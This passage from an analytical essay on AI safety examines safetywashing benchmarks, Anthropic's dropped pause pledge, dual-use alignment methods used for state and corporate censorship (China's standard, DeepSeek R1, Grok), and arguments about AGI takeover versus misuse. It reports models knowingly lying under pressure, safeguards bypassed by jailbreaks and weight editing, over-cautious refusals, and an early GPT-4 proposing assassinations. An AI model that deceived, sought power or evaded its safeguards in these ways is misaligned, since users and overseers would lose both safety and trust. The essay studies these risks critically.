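Ren and colleagues had complained that tests of truthfulness mostly measure how much a model knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether models knowingly state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3 per cent with accuracy and −59.9 per cent with honesty. None of the leading models in its comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. A company that reported only accuracy could therefore have advertised growing truthfulness while its models became less honest.

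Other work makes the correlations themselves look less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's official score had a correlation of 76 per cent with MMLU, a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless had a correlation of only 16 per cent. So the benchmark looks like a capability test or a separate safety test depending on which figure someone reports. The official score is also easy to game. Because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, more than five of the 21 models with valid results.

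Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are tested. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off (a correlation of −64 per cent) between recognizing harmless records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. With 18 models, the trade-off disappeared (+2 per cent). When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50 per cent, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which is better, but their exact percentages may not hold for the models that have since replaced those.

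AgentHarm also has the opposite problem to safetywashing, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognized only 4 per cent of harmless records on R-Judge, was the safest of the 18 models by this measure, but some of its apparent safety may come from a lack of ability.

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still be a poor guide to harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05 per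 cent of real queries, and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93 per cent. By this formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a request for sexual content about once in 110. (The paper's figure for sexual content is lower and doesn't follow from its formula.) The formula also leaves out severity, and one answer about self-harm could do more damage than hundreds of answers about sexual content.

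Safety work can still help. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores, made by different developers, differed in safety. Developers' choices may explain the difference, although the comparison can't establish the cause. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability considerably more than general gains in capability would predict.

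### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A promise is harder to check than a benchmark score. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safeguards the company would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that commitment.

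Anthropic (2026) said that the old thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it could hardly meet the most demanding requirements alone. The strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" according to a RAND report it cited. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

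Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it more personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that rigid promises can commit a company to the wrong actions when circumstances change. He also thought the old policy was starting to distort Anthropic's judgement of risk. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so could trigger a pause.

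Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe in a binding promise that it never really made. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. They think that dropping the pledge makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also point out that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

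The old pledge wasn't safetywashing in Ren and colleagues' sense, because Anthropic didn't present a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The accusation of ethics washing is more plausible. Karnofsky concedes that the pledge easily gave the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. He had also been pushing for the change for about a year, while Anthropic was still publishing revisions of the old policy. Outsiders who relied on the pledge during that year probably trusted it too much.

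But ethics washing also means trying to fend off regulation, and most of the evidence suggests Anthropic wasn't doing that. The company says it hoped that policies like its own would lead to laws, and Williams and Freund write that they did serve as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. The pledge also led Anthropic to activate stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have made its models as hard to jailbreak for these uses without something like the policy. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he also admits, against that interest, that he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

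Anthropic could have hidden the problem by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. It says it considered this and decided that it would undermine the intent of the policy. Instead it kept its existing protections, moved the more ambitious ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised regular reports on the risks of its models. It describes its new safety goals as "not hard commitments" and will grade its own progress towards them. The policy requires outside review of the risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it won't keep. Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, most recently on 8 July 2026.

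Anthropic's reasons for retreating only partly support the conclusion that tying safeguards to capability thresholds was always an empty idea. The ambiguity of the tests is a problem with the idea itself, and a government that wrote the same thresholds into law would face it too. But a law that bound every developer in the race would largely remove the fear of falling behind, which is a problem for a company acting alone.

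## Dual use: alignment methods that serve whoever controls them

Critics of Anthropic's old pledge complained that it promised more than it delivered, whereas people who worry about dual use complain that the research works and will work for anyone. Biologists have argued about dual-use research for longer than AI researchers have, and their best-known dispute shows the assumption behind this complaint.

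### Bird flu and missiles

Almost any biological research could help someone do harm, so US policy focuses on a narrower class called "dual use research of concern". This is research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The definition would cover most of microbiology if it didn't include the word "directly".

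In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka's version was a hybrid with a human flu strain. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

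Opponents of the restriction answered that health officials needed to know the mutations to recognize a dangerous strain in poultry. Flu researchers paused this kind of work in January 2012, and a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both in full in May and June.

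Both sides' arguments depended on the results being sound, since a recipe that didn't work would not help a terrorist and a list of irrelevant mutations would not help anyone monitoring poultry. Facts about the experiments also affected the size of the danger. Fouchier's virus looked less alarming than early reports had suggested once he clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. But the board never gave errors in the details as a reason to hold them back.

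The mathematician Norbert Wiener had made a similar decision after the Second World War. In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, Wiener (1947) refused to give one of his wartime papers to a researcher working on guided missiles for an aircraft company. He thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He also believed that guided missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He was too sweeping about missiles, which armies later also used to shoot down aircraft. But he never suggested that his mathematics was wrong, and he would have had little reason to withhold it if it had been useless for missiles.

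Wiener conceded that his refusal was only a protest "pro forma", because the government owned the paper and the researcher could get it with enough effort. His decision about future work had more substance, since he did not expect to publish anything that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". In *Pure Science*, a column for the American socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". Alignment researchers who regret how others use RLHF are in a similar position, but refusing to share the 2017 results now would achieve even less, because anyone can read them.

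### Two meanings of "dual use" in alignment research

Alignment researchers use "dual use" as biologists do, for work that can be used for good or harm, but also for work that advances both alignment and capabilities. RLHF is dual-use in both senses. A ministry can use it to teach a model the party line, and a company can use it to turn a raw language model into a product that people will pay for. Critics of Paul Christiano's work on RLHF were mostly worried that it would advance capabilities.

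Other work fits only one of the two senses. A list of political questions that a model must refuse can help a censor, but it doesn't make the model more capable. A technique that keeps a model reliable on unfamiliar inputs might make AI agents much more useful without particularly helping a censor.

The two senses are easy to confuse because both involve a warning that alignment research could do harm. The capabilities sense is also unclear in itself, because researchers usually judge whether a method advances "alignment" or "capabilities" by how it changes today's models, but they ultimately care whether it makes a good future more likely. A method might improve today's models in both respects and then make a dangerous kind of AI practical before anyone knows how to build a safe one. Or it might be a step towards safe designs that nobody would otherwise have reached. The outcome depends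 on what other researchers do next, much as Critch argued that the value of safety work depends on how people apply it.

The two senses also call for different precautions. Keeping a method private for five years might help if the danger is that powerful AI will arrive too soon, but it would do little to stop a government that will still want to censor five years from now.

### The censor's toolkit

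Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that better alignment methods also give malicious actors better tools for controlling information. They presented their paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

Alignment methods leave open whose intentions and values count, though researchers tend to hear "alignment" as a description of something good. RLHF works the same way whether a company tells human raters to mark down racist jokes or a ministry tells them to mark down criticism of the president. Newer methods replace many of the raters' judgements with written guidelines. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and the developers then use the results for training. A censor might find this more convenient, because rewriting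 a list is easier than recruiting and briefing new raters.

Ball and Hackemann distinguish two harms: censorship, which keeps information from users, and manipulation, which gives them distorted facts or biased answers, often without their knowledge. They think governments and the companies that train large models are best placed to do either on a large scale. Governments seldom build the models themselves, but they can compel companies by law. People who adapt someone else's model usually have fewer resources and reach fewer users.

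Every alignment method suppresses or changes some output, so the argument needs a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who cannot see or challenge the decisions. They intend these criteria to identify the clear cases, and accept that societies disagree about others, such as the line between free speech and hate speech.

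Training a model not to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre clearly meets the human rights criterion, but the criterion is less helpful in harder cases. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Ball and Hackemann cite, permits legal limits on rights for reasons such as public order and the rights of others. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb also restricts access to information, and anyone who thinks the refusal is justified is relying on these exceptions. The criterion about private interests is vaguer still. Most commercial decisions serve a few owners, and users of a closed model can rarely see or appeal its developer's decisions. Read literally, the criterion might cover a popular chatbot whose developer has quietly trained it to recommend the developer's other products, and perhaps it should.

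Ball and Hackemann then compare three places where a developer, or someone with power over the developer, can intervene. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Filtering the training data | Post-training | Controls at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The initial training process | The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training | The running service |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
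| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Suppose a government wants to stop a model from discussing a massacre. The developer could remove every mention of it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, which only a rich organization can afford. The retrained model couldn't describe the event unless someone supplied the information later. Post-training, which includes RLHF, is cheaper, but it only trains the model to withhold information it still contains.

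The easiest option is to control the model while it runs, without changing it. The developer can put a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, in front of every conversation, or use a separate program to block certain questions and answers. Changing an instruction takes minutes. But anyone who obtains the model itself can run it without any of these controls.

### What the Chinese rules require

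Ball and Hackemann's main evidence comes from China. In August 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, brought in rules that require AI-generated content to uphold "socialist core values" and prohibit output that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) adds that training data must come from "lawful sources", which excludes material the authorities have censored.

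Ball and Hackemann's figures for how companies comply come from a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces the passage. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter for the requirement that companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models give safe answers. The passage names no source for the 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline, about half of them political.

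Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* (2024) quotes the *Financial Times* on the reviews. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special team from the regulator came to the office and carried out the audit in the conference room. The company failed the first time, for reasons that weren't very clear, had to ask its peers for advice, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

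The published rules contain much smaller numbers. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, specifies at least 2,000 test questions and at least 500 that a model must refuse. The newspaper may still be right, because these numbers are minimums in an appendix of reference methods and the regulator may well have asked for more in its own reviews. But the standard doesn't confirm the larger figures, which rest on press reports.

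Under the standard, the list of questions to refuse must cover 17 types of risk, with at least 20 questions on each. Eight types come under "socialist core values" and nine concern discrimination. Only three of the 17 are plainly political: subverting state power, harming national security or the national image, and undermining national unity. A company could therefore meet the minimum with 60 plainly political questions out of 500, or 12 per cent, so the standard does not require half the refusals to be political.

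It could also include far more, because the categories can be stretched. China Media Project describes a set of sample questions, partly created by a key body in the drafting process, in which advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. Even academic research and public art can count as "terrorism and extremism".

Much of the standard would look familiar to a Western AI company. It covers pornography, incitement to violence, breaches of privacy, and discrimination by gender, age or health. But ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* calls political censorship the standard's bottom line. An earlier technical document also told developers to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but the draft national standard left this out.

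To test refusals, an assessor draws at least 300 questions from the list the model must refuse and at least 300 from a list it must answer. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. A model that answers 15 of 300 forbidden questions therefore passes, though that failure rate would be far too high for choosing military targets.

The list of questions to answer must include some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a general-purpose model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all. In a separate test, at least 90 per cent of its answers must be free of all the listed risks. In Ball and Hackemann's terms, this gives developers a reason to add manipulation to censorship. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* found similar behaviour in a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 model,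 which consistently answered sensitive questions with the government's standard framing. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, though the model came out before the standard took effect.

### Alignment methods or older filters?

Some of these controls did not come from alignment research. Under the standard, companies must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it at least once a week, and reject a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". They can also suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. Censors used keyword lists on search engines and social media long before chatbots were trained with RLHF.

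Other parts do involve alignment methods. The standard suggests fine-tuning models on safety data, and requires a reviewer to approve every item in that data. It also calls for further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other methods to deal with problems that appear later. The 90 per cent test applies to the model's own output before any further processing, so a company can't pass it by filtering the output of an uncensored model. This is better evidence for Ball and Hackemann's argument than the number of questions, because the authorities are asking for a change in the model.

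Several of Ball and Hackemann's own examples are weaker. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. That looks like an output filter, which could have been a simple keyword list. Ball and Hackemann also cite research showing that Western models censor themselves when prompted in simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the Chinese government's influence on the available training text. If so, ordinary censorship of publications and the internet produced the effect, and nobody had to apply an alignment method.

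DeepSeek's R1 is a better case because its weights are public, so researchers can run it without the company's online service. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that the model censored, and found that the censorship reflected political sensitivities particular to China. The behaviour also carried over, imperfectly, to models trained on R1's answers, a process called distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this suggests a choice made during training or alignment, since a filter only in the online service would not be part of the model.

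*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1 as a model that its developers trained with RLHF under constraints set by the state. Independent groups have since edited its weights to remove the refusals while largely preserving its scores on other tests. Much of the censorship therefore most likely came from post-training. If the developers had kept the facts out of the training data, editing the weights could have stopped the model from refusing but couldn't have supplied the missing facts.

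*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) offers the most careful test of whether politics explains the refusals. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the place a request concerned. Models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse if that place was China than if it was foreign or fictional. In another, the researchers varied whether the request could help people organize and whether it supported the government. Whether it could help people organize mattered more, and the models were more likely to refuse such requests even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government.

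Ordinary concern about dangerous content would hardly explain that pattern. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of training and other controls, but the difference between China and other places also appeared in open-weight models.

A refusal on its own proves much less. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian models very often refused questions about political figures when asked in Russian, which could reflect rules for a domestic audience. But some of the refusals it counted were cases where a model said it didn't know who the person was. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 also refused politically sensitive prompts with almost no malicious intent, and that the country involved made no difference to refusals. Safety training may simply have made Llama too cautious. The experiment that changed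 only the place is better evidence of whether Chinese models treat China differently.

### The changes to Grok

Ball and Hackemann's main example of private control is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence, and Grok's tone soon shifted. In May 2025, its answers began to include claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann write that Musk's model "was purposely realigned to promote his specific political agenda".

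xAI gave a different explanation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt on 14 May, as it had blamed one for an incident in February. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's own policies. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had got around the usual review.

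xAI had an obvious interest in calling the change unauthorized, so its word doesn't settle the matter. But the published evidence doesn't show that Musk ordered it either. It does show that somebody with access could change what a widely used chatbot said about politics in a few hours, which is arguably the more worrying part of Ball and Hackemann's claim.

Grok also shows how imprecise such control can be. When xAI later told the model to be more "politically incorrect", the model praised Hitler and gave antisemitic answers. This method would have worked badly for someone who wanted to shift opinion quietly.

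It is debatable whether editing a system prompt counts as using an alignment method, since anyone can write an instruction. Ball and Hackemann classify it as a layer of alignment that developers apply at run time. A better reason to include it is that the instruction works only because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions. Without that training, a language model might just continue the text. Whoever changed Grok's prompt probably benefited from RLHF without needing to know anything about it.

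### Objections

Alignment methods make it easier for a government to censor AI and still benefit from it, because a model can help with tax forms and computer code while avoiding criticism of the ruling party. Governments can also censor AI by banning a model, and Western chatbots are not available in China. Ball and Hackemann mention this objection without answering it directly, but their evidence suggests an answer. A ban deprives the country of a useful product, and the Chinese authorities want an AI industry as well as censorship, which is why their standard limits how often a model may refuse.

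Global Voices describes a wider shift in Chinese censorship from labour-intensive methods to AI. But the objection is right that censorship doesn't depend on alignment research. To estimate the harm, we would need to compare what censors can do now with what they could have done using only bans, keyword lists and human staff. Ball and Hackemann don't attempt this comparison, so their evidence shows that misuse happens but not how much difference alignment methods make.

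Another objection is that the law already restrains misuse, at least in liberal democracies. Courts protect free speech, and the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act outlaw some forms of manipulation. Ball and Hackemann reply that these protections depend on governments being willing and able to enforce them, even against foreign models. Many countries have no such laws, and the Trump administration repealed existing American rules. The US Constitution would probably prevent the government from requiring a chatbot to favor it, but might also protect a private owner who chose to slant one.

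Some people might conclude that alignment research should stop. Ball and Hackemann put the libertarian case for this fairly. Adults can write extremist pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to check every document. On this view, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) are a kind of "freedom insurance", like software for evading internet censorship.

They reply that poorly aligned models also do serious harm, citing reported suicides linked to chatbots and the help that criminals and terrorists could get from a model without safeguards. They add that the stakes rise as AI systems act with less supervision. This is a good argument against stopping all alignment research, but it doesn't show that every project is worth doing. The bird flu board had the intermediate option of publishing the conclusions without the methods. Researchers could consider something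 similar for work that makes refusals harder to evade, though it would then mainly benefit the few companies that could still see it.

Weak safeguards currently give users some protection against censorship by whoever controls a model. *R1dacted* reports that a simple change of prompt gets past most of R1's censorship, and *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that the strictest models were not the hardest to circumvent. If research on safeguards succeeds, it will be harder to get around censorship, and also harder to get a model's help with a bomb.

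### When the state is the misuser

Ball and Hackemann's first proposed remedy is auditing. They want companies to disclose their alignment policies, data and methods, at least to independent auditors. The EU's AI Act already requires some disclosure to the authorities. Disclosure could work reasonably well against a company that slants its chatbot, if the country's regulator wants to catch it. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders check them for political instructions but doesn't show the effects of training.

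If the state is misusing a model, disclosure to the authorities gives the information to the people responsible. China already audits models thoroughly. Under its national standard, assessors read training records, check how companies instruct their annotators and count refusals. Ball and Hackemann also call for "verifiable alignment", which would let users check what values a model has learned. A censor could use the same techniques to check that a company had complied. Ball and Hackemann concede that the debate has not yet produced an answer for cases where the state is the malicious actor, or where the law cannot effectively reach a company.

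They suggest benchmarks that outsiders can run without the developer's cooperation. Such benchmarks have some value even against a hostile state, since the studies of R1 and other Chinese models didn't need Beijing's permission. The results can warn a foreign company considering building a product on one of these models. But they can't make the government change its rules, and users in China probably already know that their local chatbot avoids politics.

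Competing models help people who are free to switch. Ball and Hackemann compare them to a diverse press, because no single model is likely to be neutral. They also worry that a company might apply the strictest country's rules to all its users to save the expense of maintaining separate versions. Competition is a good defence against that, but it does little for people inside the strictest country, whose government can ban the alternatives. Edited, uncensored versions of R1 exist, but China blocked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, in 2023.

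The remaining proposal is to make users and researchers more aware. Research on misinformation suggests that even short courses can help people spot misleading material. For researchers, Ball and Hackemann want more serious impact statements, where authors discuss how their work might affect society. They cite an analysis of statements from NeurIPS 2020, another leading conference, which found that most authors engaged superficially and emphasized the benefits. ICML's guidelines allow a standard sentence when the implications are already well established.

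A serious impact statement for a paper on resisting jailbreaks might explain who else would want a model whose refusals users can't get around, and how much the new method adds to what censors already have. Writing one could lead some researchers to choose different problems, or to design methods that outsiders can more easily detect. But a censor can read the paper whatever the statement says. An impact statement gives nobody power comparable to that used in the bird flu case, when an expert board reviewed the work before publication and the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper abroad.

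None of these remedies would do much to restrain a government that controls both its regulators and its market. A company can refuse to serve that market, as Google largely did when it stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010. Like Wiener, Google withdrew from the work but did not stop it, and Chinese users were left with search engines that did censor. Ways around the controls, such as jailbreaks and edited models, help people in such a country more directly, but they depend on weaknesses that alignment researchers elsewhere are trying to remove.

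## Whether better alignment makes misuse worse

A censor can do only so much with a chatbot, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be far more capable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in the journal Philosophical Studies that AGI could cause a catastrophe by taking control away from humanity if its goals differed from its makers' goals. But if it faithfully served its makers or users, they argue, those people could use it to take control themselves.

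Alignment research might therefore make one kind of catastrophe less likely and another more likely. Whether it helps on balance would depend on the size of each risk, and the risk of misuse depends a good deal on who controls the AI.

### Why both kinds of AGI could be dangerous

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume that AGI will pursue goals, since companies have strong incentives to build autonomous agents, and that it could dominate humanity if it tried. The usual reason for thinking that a misaligned AGI would try is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro made influential. It holds that some things, such as power and resources, are useful for almost any goal. An AGI whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off. So it would have a reason to seize resources and stop people from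 interfering, even if it was not hostile to them.

The case against aligned AGI also assumes that AGI would be very powerful, but here the danger comes from its principal, whose goals it pursues however thoughtless or malicious they are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human deserves to be trusted with that much power, and if many people had access to the AGI, any of them could try to subjugate the rest. A misaligned AGI might do terrible damage, but it wouldn't reliably pursue a would-be dictator's goals.

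People who doubt that any AI will become powerful enough to overcome everyone else can reject both arguments. But someone who accepts that an AI acting for itself will become that powerful will find it much harder to deny that an AI acting for a person will too.

### Would a misaligned AGI seek power?

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has questioned how useful extreme power would be to an AGI. Whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternatives, and for many goals a moderate amount of power might do as well as total power. Trying to disempower humanity would also have drawbacks, so an AGI might do better to work directly on its goal.

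Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that this depends on the goal. "Have fun tonight" is limited in time and place, but an AGI with the goal "maximize pleasure" could always use more resources. They expect developers to build AIs with such open-ended goals because the incentives are strong. An AGI could also work directly on its goal while gathering power, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways. As for what an AGI might lose by attempting a takeover, they think a sufficiently superior one would succeed easily. That last reply assumes a large advantage, since an AGI only slightly more capable than its opponents would have a lot to lose by attacking them.

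Other critics doubt that AGI will have a single goal to maximize. Training might instead produce habits triggered by different situations, much as people often act without working out the best way to reach a goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think AGI would still be able to plan, because planning is a flexible way to solve problems, and that planning would identify power as useful. Even habits could include seeking power, since training keeps the habits that bring rewards. But they accept that an AGI with limited goals or without a single consistent aim might be less likely to take extreme measures.

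They compare misaligned AGI to the arrival of superintelligent aliens who could enslave or destroy us. Even if every theory about the aliens' motives were wrong, the situation would still be uncomfortably dangerous. The analogy is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't help estimate how likely a takeover is. They claim only that the argument from instrumental convergence is credible given current research, and that establishing it would require extensive empirical evidence.

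### Friederich's argument from definition

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung took the case against aligned AGI partly from the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that the danger follows from what "aligned" means. A completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so it would not resist if they wanted to dominate other people. Friederich thought they might use it as a weapon or to secure a dictatorship. A dictator might also give the AGI so much authority that it escaped his control after all.

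He also argued that the danger from aligned AGI can last longer. Misaligned AGI is most dangerous during the transition to a world with AGI, and that danger largely ends if researchers learn how to align it. Aligned AGI stays dangerous for as long as it exists, because even if its first operators are decent people, power can corrupt them, and others will eventually replace them.

Friederich proposed that liberal democracies develop AGI that doesn't answer to any particular person. It would respect human rights and resist attempts to seize control of it. He compared this AGI to a constitutional court and to academia, whose norms help it withstand pressure from powerful interests.

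The best reply to the argument from definition is that it leaves open whose goals the AGI follows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the people whose goals it follows the alignment target. If the target is a company's board, everyone else is at risk, but if it includes everyone whose interests matter morally, the AGI has no outsiders to disregard. In principle, then, an AGI could be aligned without creating a high risk of misuse, though no company has much incentive to build one like that.

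Friederich's alternative is an AGI that respects human rights and would refuse a dictator's orders. To build one, somebody probably has to choose its goals and make them hold, and the methods for doing this would also help someone who wanted to choose worse goals. His proposal might therefore still require the research that makes an obedient AGI possible, even though it avoids building one.

Alignment is also a matter of degree. A partly aligned AGI might be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable to help a dictator seize it. It might also pose both dangers, because a single successful misuse of a powerful enough system could be catastrophic.

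The risk of misuse also depends on whether an AGI keeps up with changes in its principal's goals. Suppose a minister has an AGI that collects taxes and then decides to use it against his rivals. A statically aligned AGI would keep his original goals and go on collecting taxes, while a dynamically aligned one would adopt his new goals. Static alignment would make this kind of misuse harder, but it would also make it harder for a good government to change a policy that had turned out badly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current techniques produce.

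Because of these possibilities, they describe a tradeoff rather than a proven dilemma. Whether we have to choose between a takeover and misuse depends on how particular techniques work and who can use them, not on the meaning of "alignment".

### The bad principal problem

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and foundations on how to support alignment work without making matters worse. One danger it describes is the "bad principal problem", in which better alignment helps a principal who wants to misuse an AI system. The system becomes more useful to them and less likely to cause an accident that hurts them. A totalitarian government, for example, might use such a system for mass surveillance.

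This problem is limited because the person who wants to misuse an AI is often not its principal. Guest and colleagues point out that GPT-4, to the extent that it is aligned, is aligned with its developer, OpenAI. If a user asks GPT-4 for help with a biological weapon, better alignment with OpenAI should make the model more likely to refuse. Better alignment can therefore reduce misuse by customers, but it can also make misuse by the company easier.

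That limit depends on the developer remaining the principal. Anyone with a model's weights can retrain a copy to serve them and so become its new principal. The original developer's good intentions may then have little effect on how the copy behaves. Guest and colleagues report that in 2023, removing most of the safety features from a large language model in this way took only hundreds of dollars and consumer-grade computers. Scale AI openly did something similar with Defense Llama.

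Some writers on AI safety forums go further and describe alignment as a path to power. Past dictators depended on other people, which limited their power. Stalin could never be sure that his subordinates were loyal, and the East German secret police relied on informants who made mistakes or changed sides. An obedient AI would remove that limit. On this view, researchers who make AI more controllable may be helping the most ruthless people above all, and should consider keeping their methods private.

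But a misaligned AI wouldn't have a dictator's weaknesses either. It could coordinate with copies of itself, and the AI would hold the power instead of a person. Keeping alignment methods private makes people safer only if those who lack them hold back from building powerful AI. Some might, because a ruler who fears his own AI will turn on him may do without it until somebody offers a method that seems safe.

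The forum argument is also too broad, because safety research includes very different kinds of work. A method for making models follow orders is much more useful to a dictator than a demonstration that a model can deceive its developers, which would help him little and might even deter him from using AI.

### Which current techniques raise the risk

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the methods researchers now use on language models, because future AGI might well be built around similar models. They conclude that two groups of techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse.

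Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call one group of alignment techniques "learning from feedback". It includes RLHF, Constitutional AI and direct preference optimization, a simpler method that trains a model on people's preferences without first building a separate reward model. Companies use these techniques to make models helpful, honest and harmless. But a model trained to be helpful and honest also gives better answers to people with dangerous aims. Harmlessness training works against this, but it is easy to get around or undo. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a model without enough training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous.

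Guest and colleagues give the example of an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible before a further round made it more harmless. Between the two rounds, a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI. The model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, named them and gave reasons for each. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned to release this version. The account is good evidence that helpfulness training alone can produce a model that assists almost anyone with almost anything. It doesn't show how much the training added, because a skilled user might have got similar answers from the model before any RLHF.

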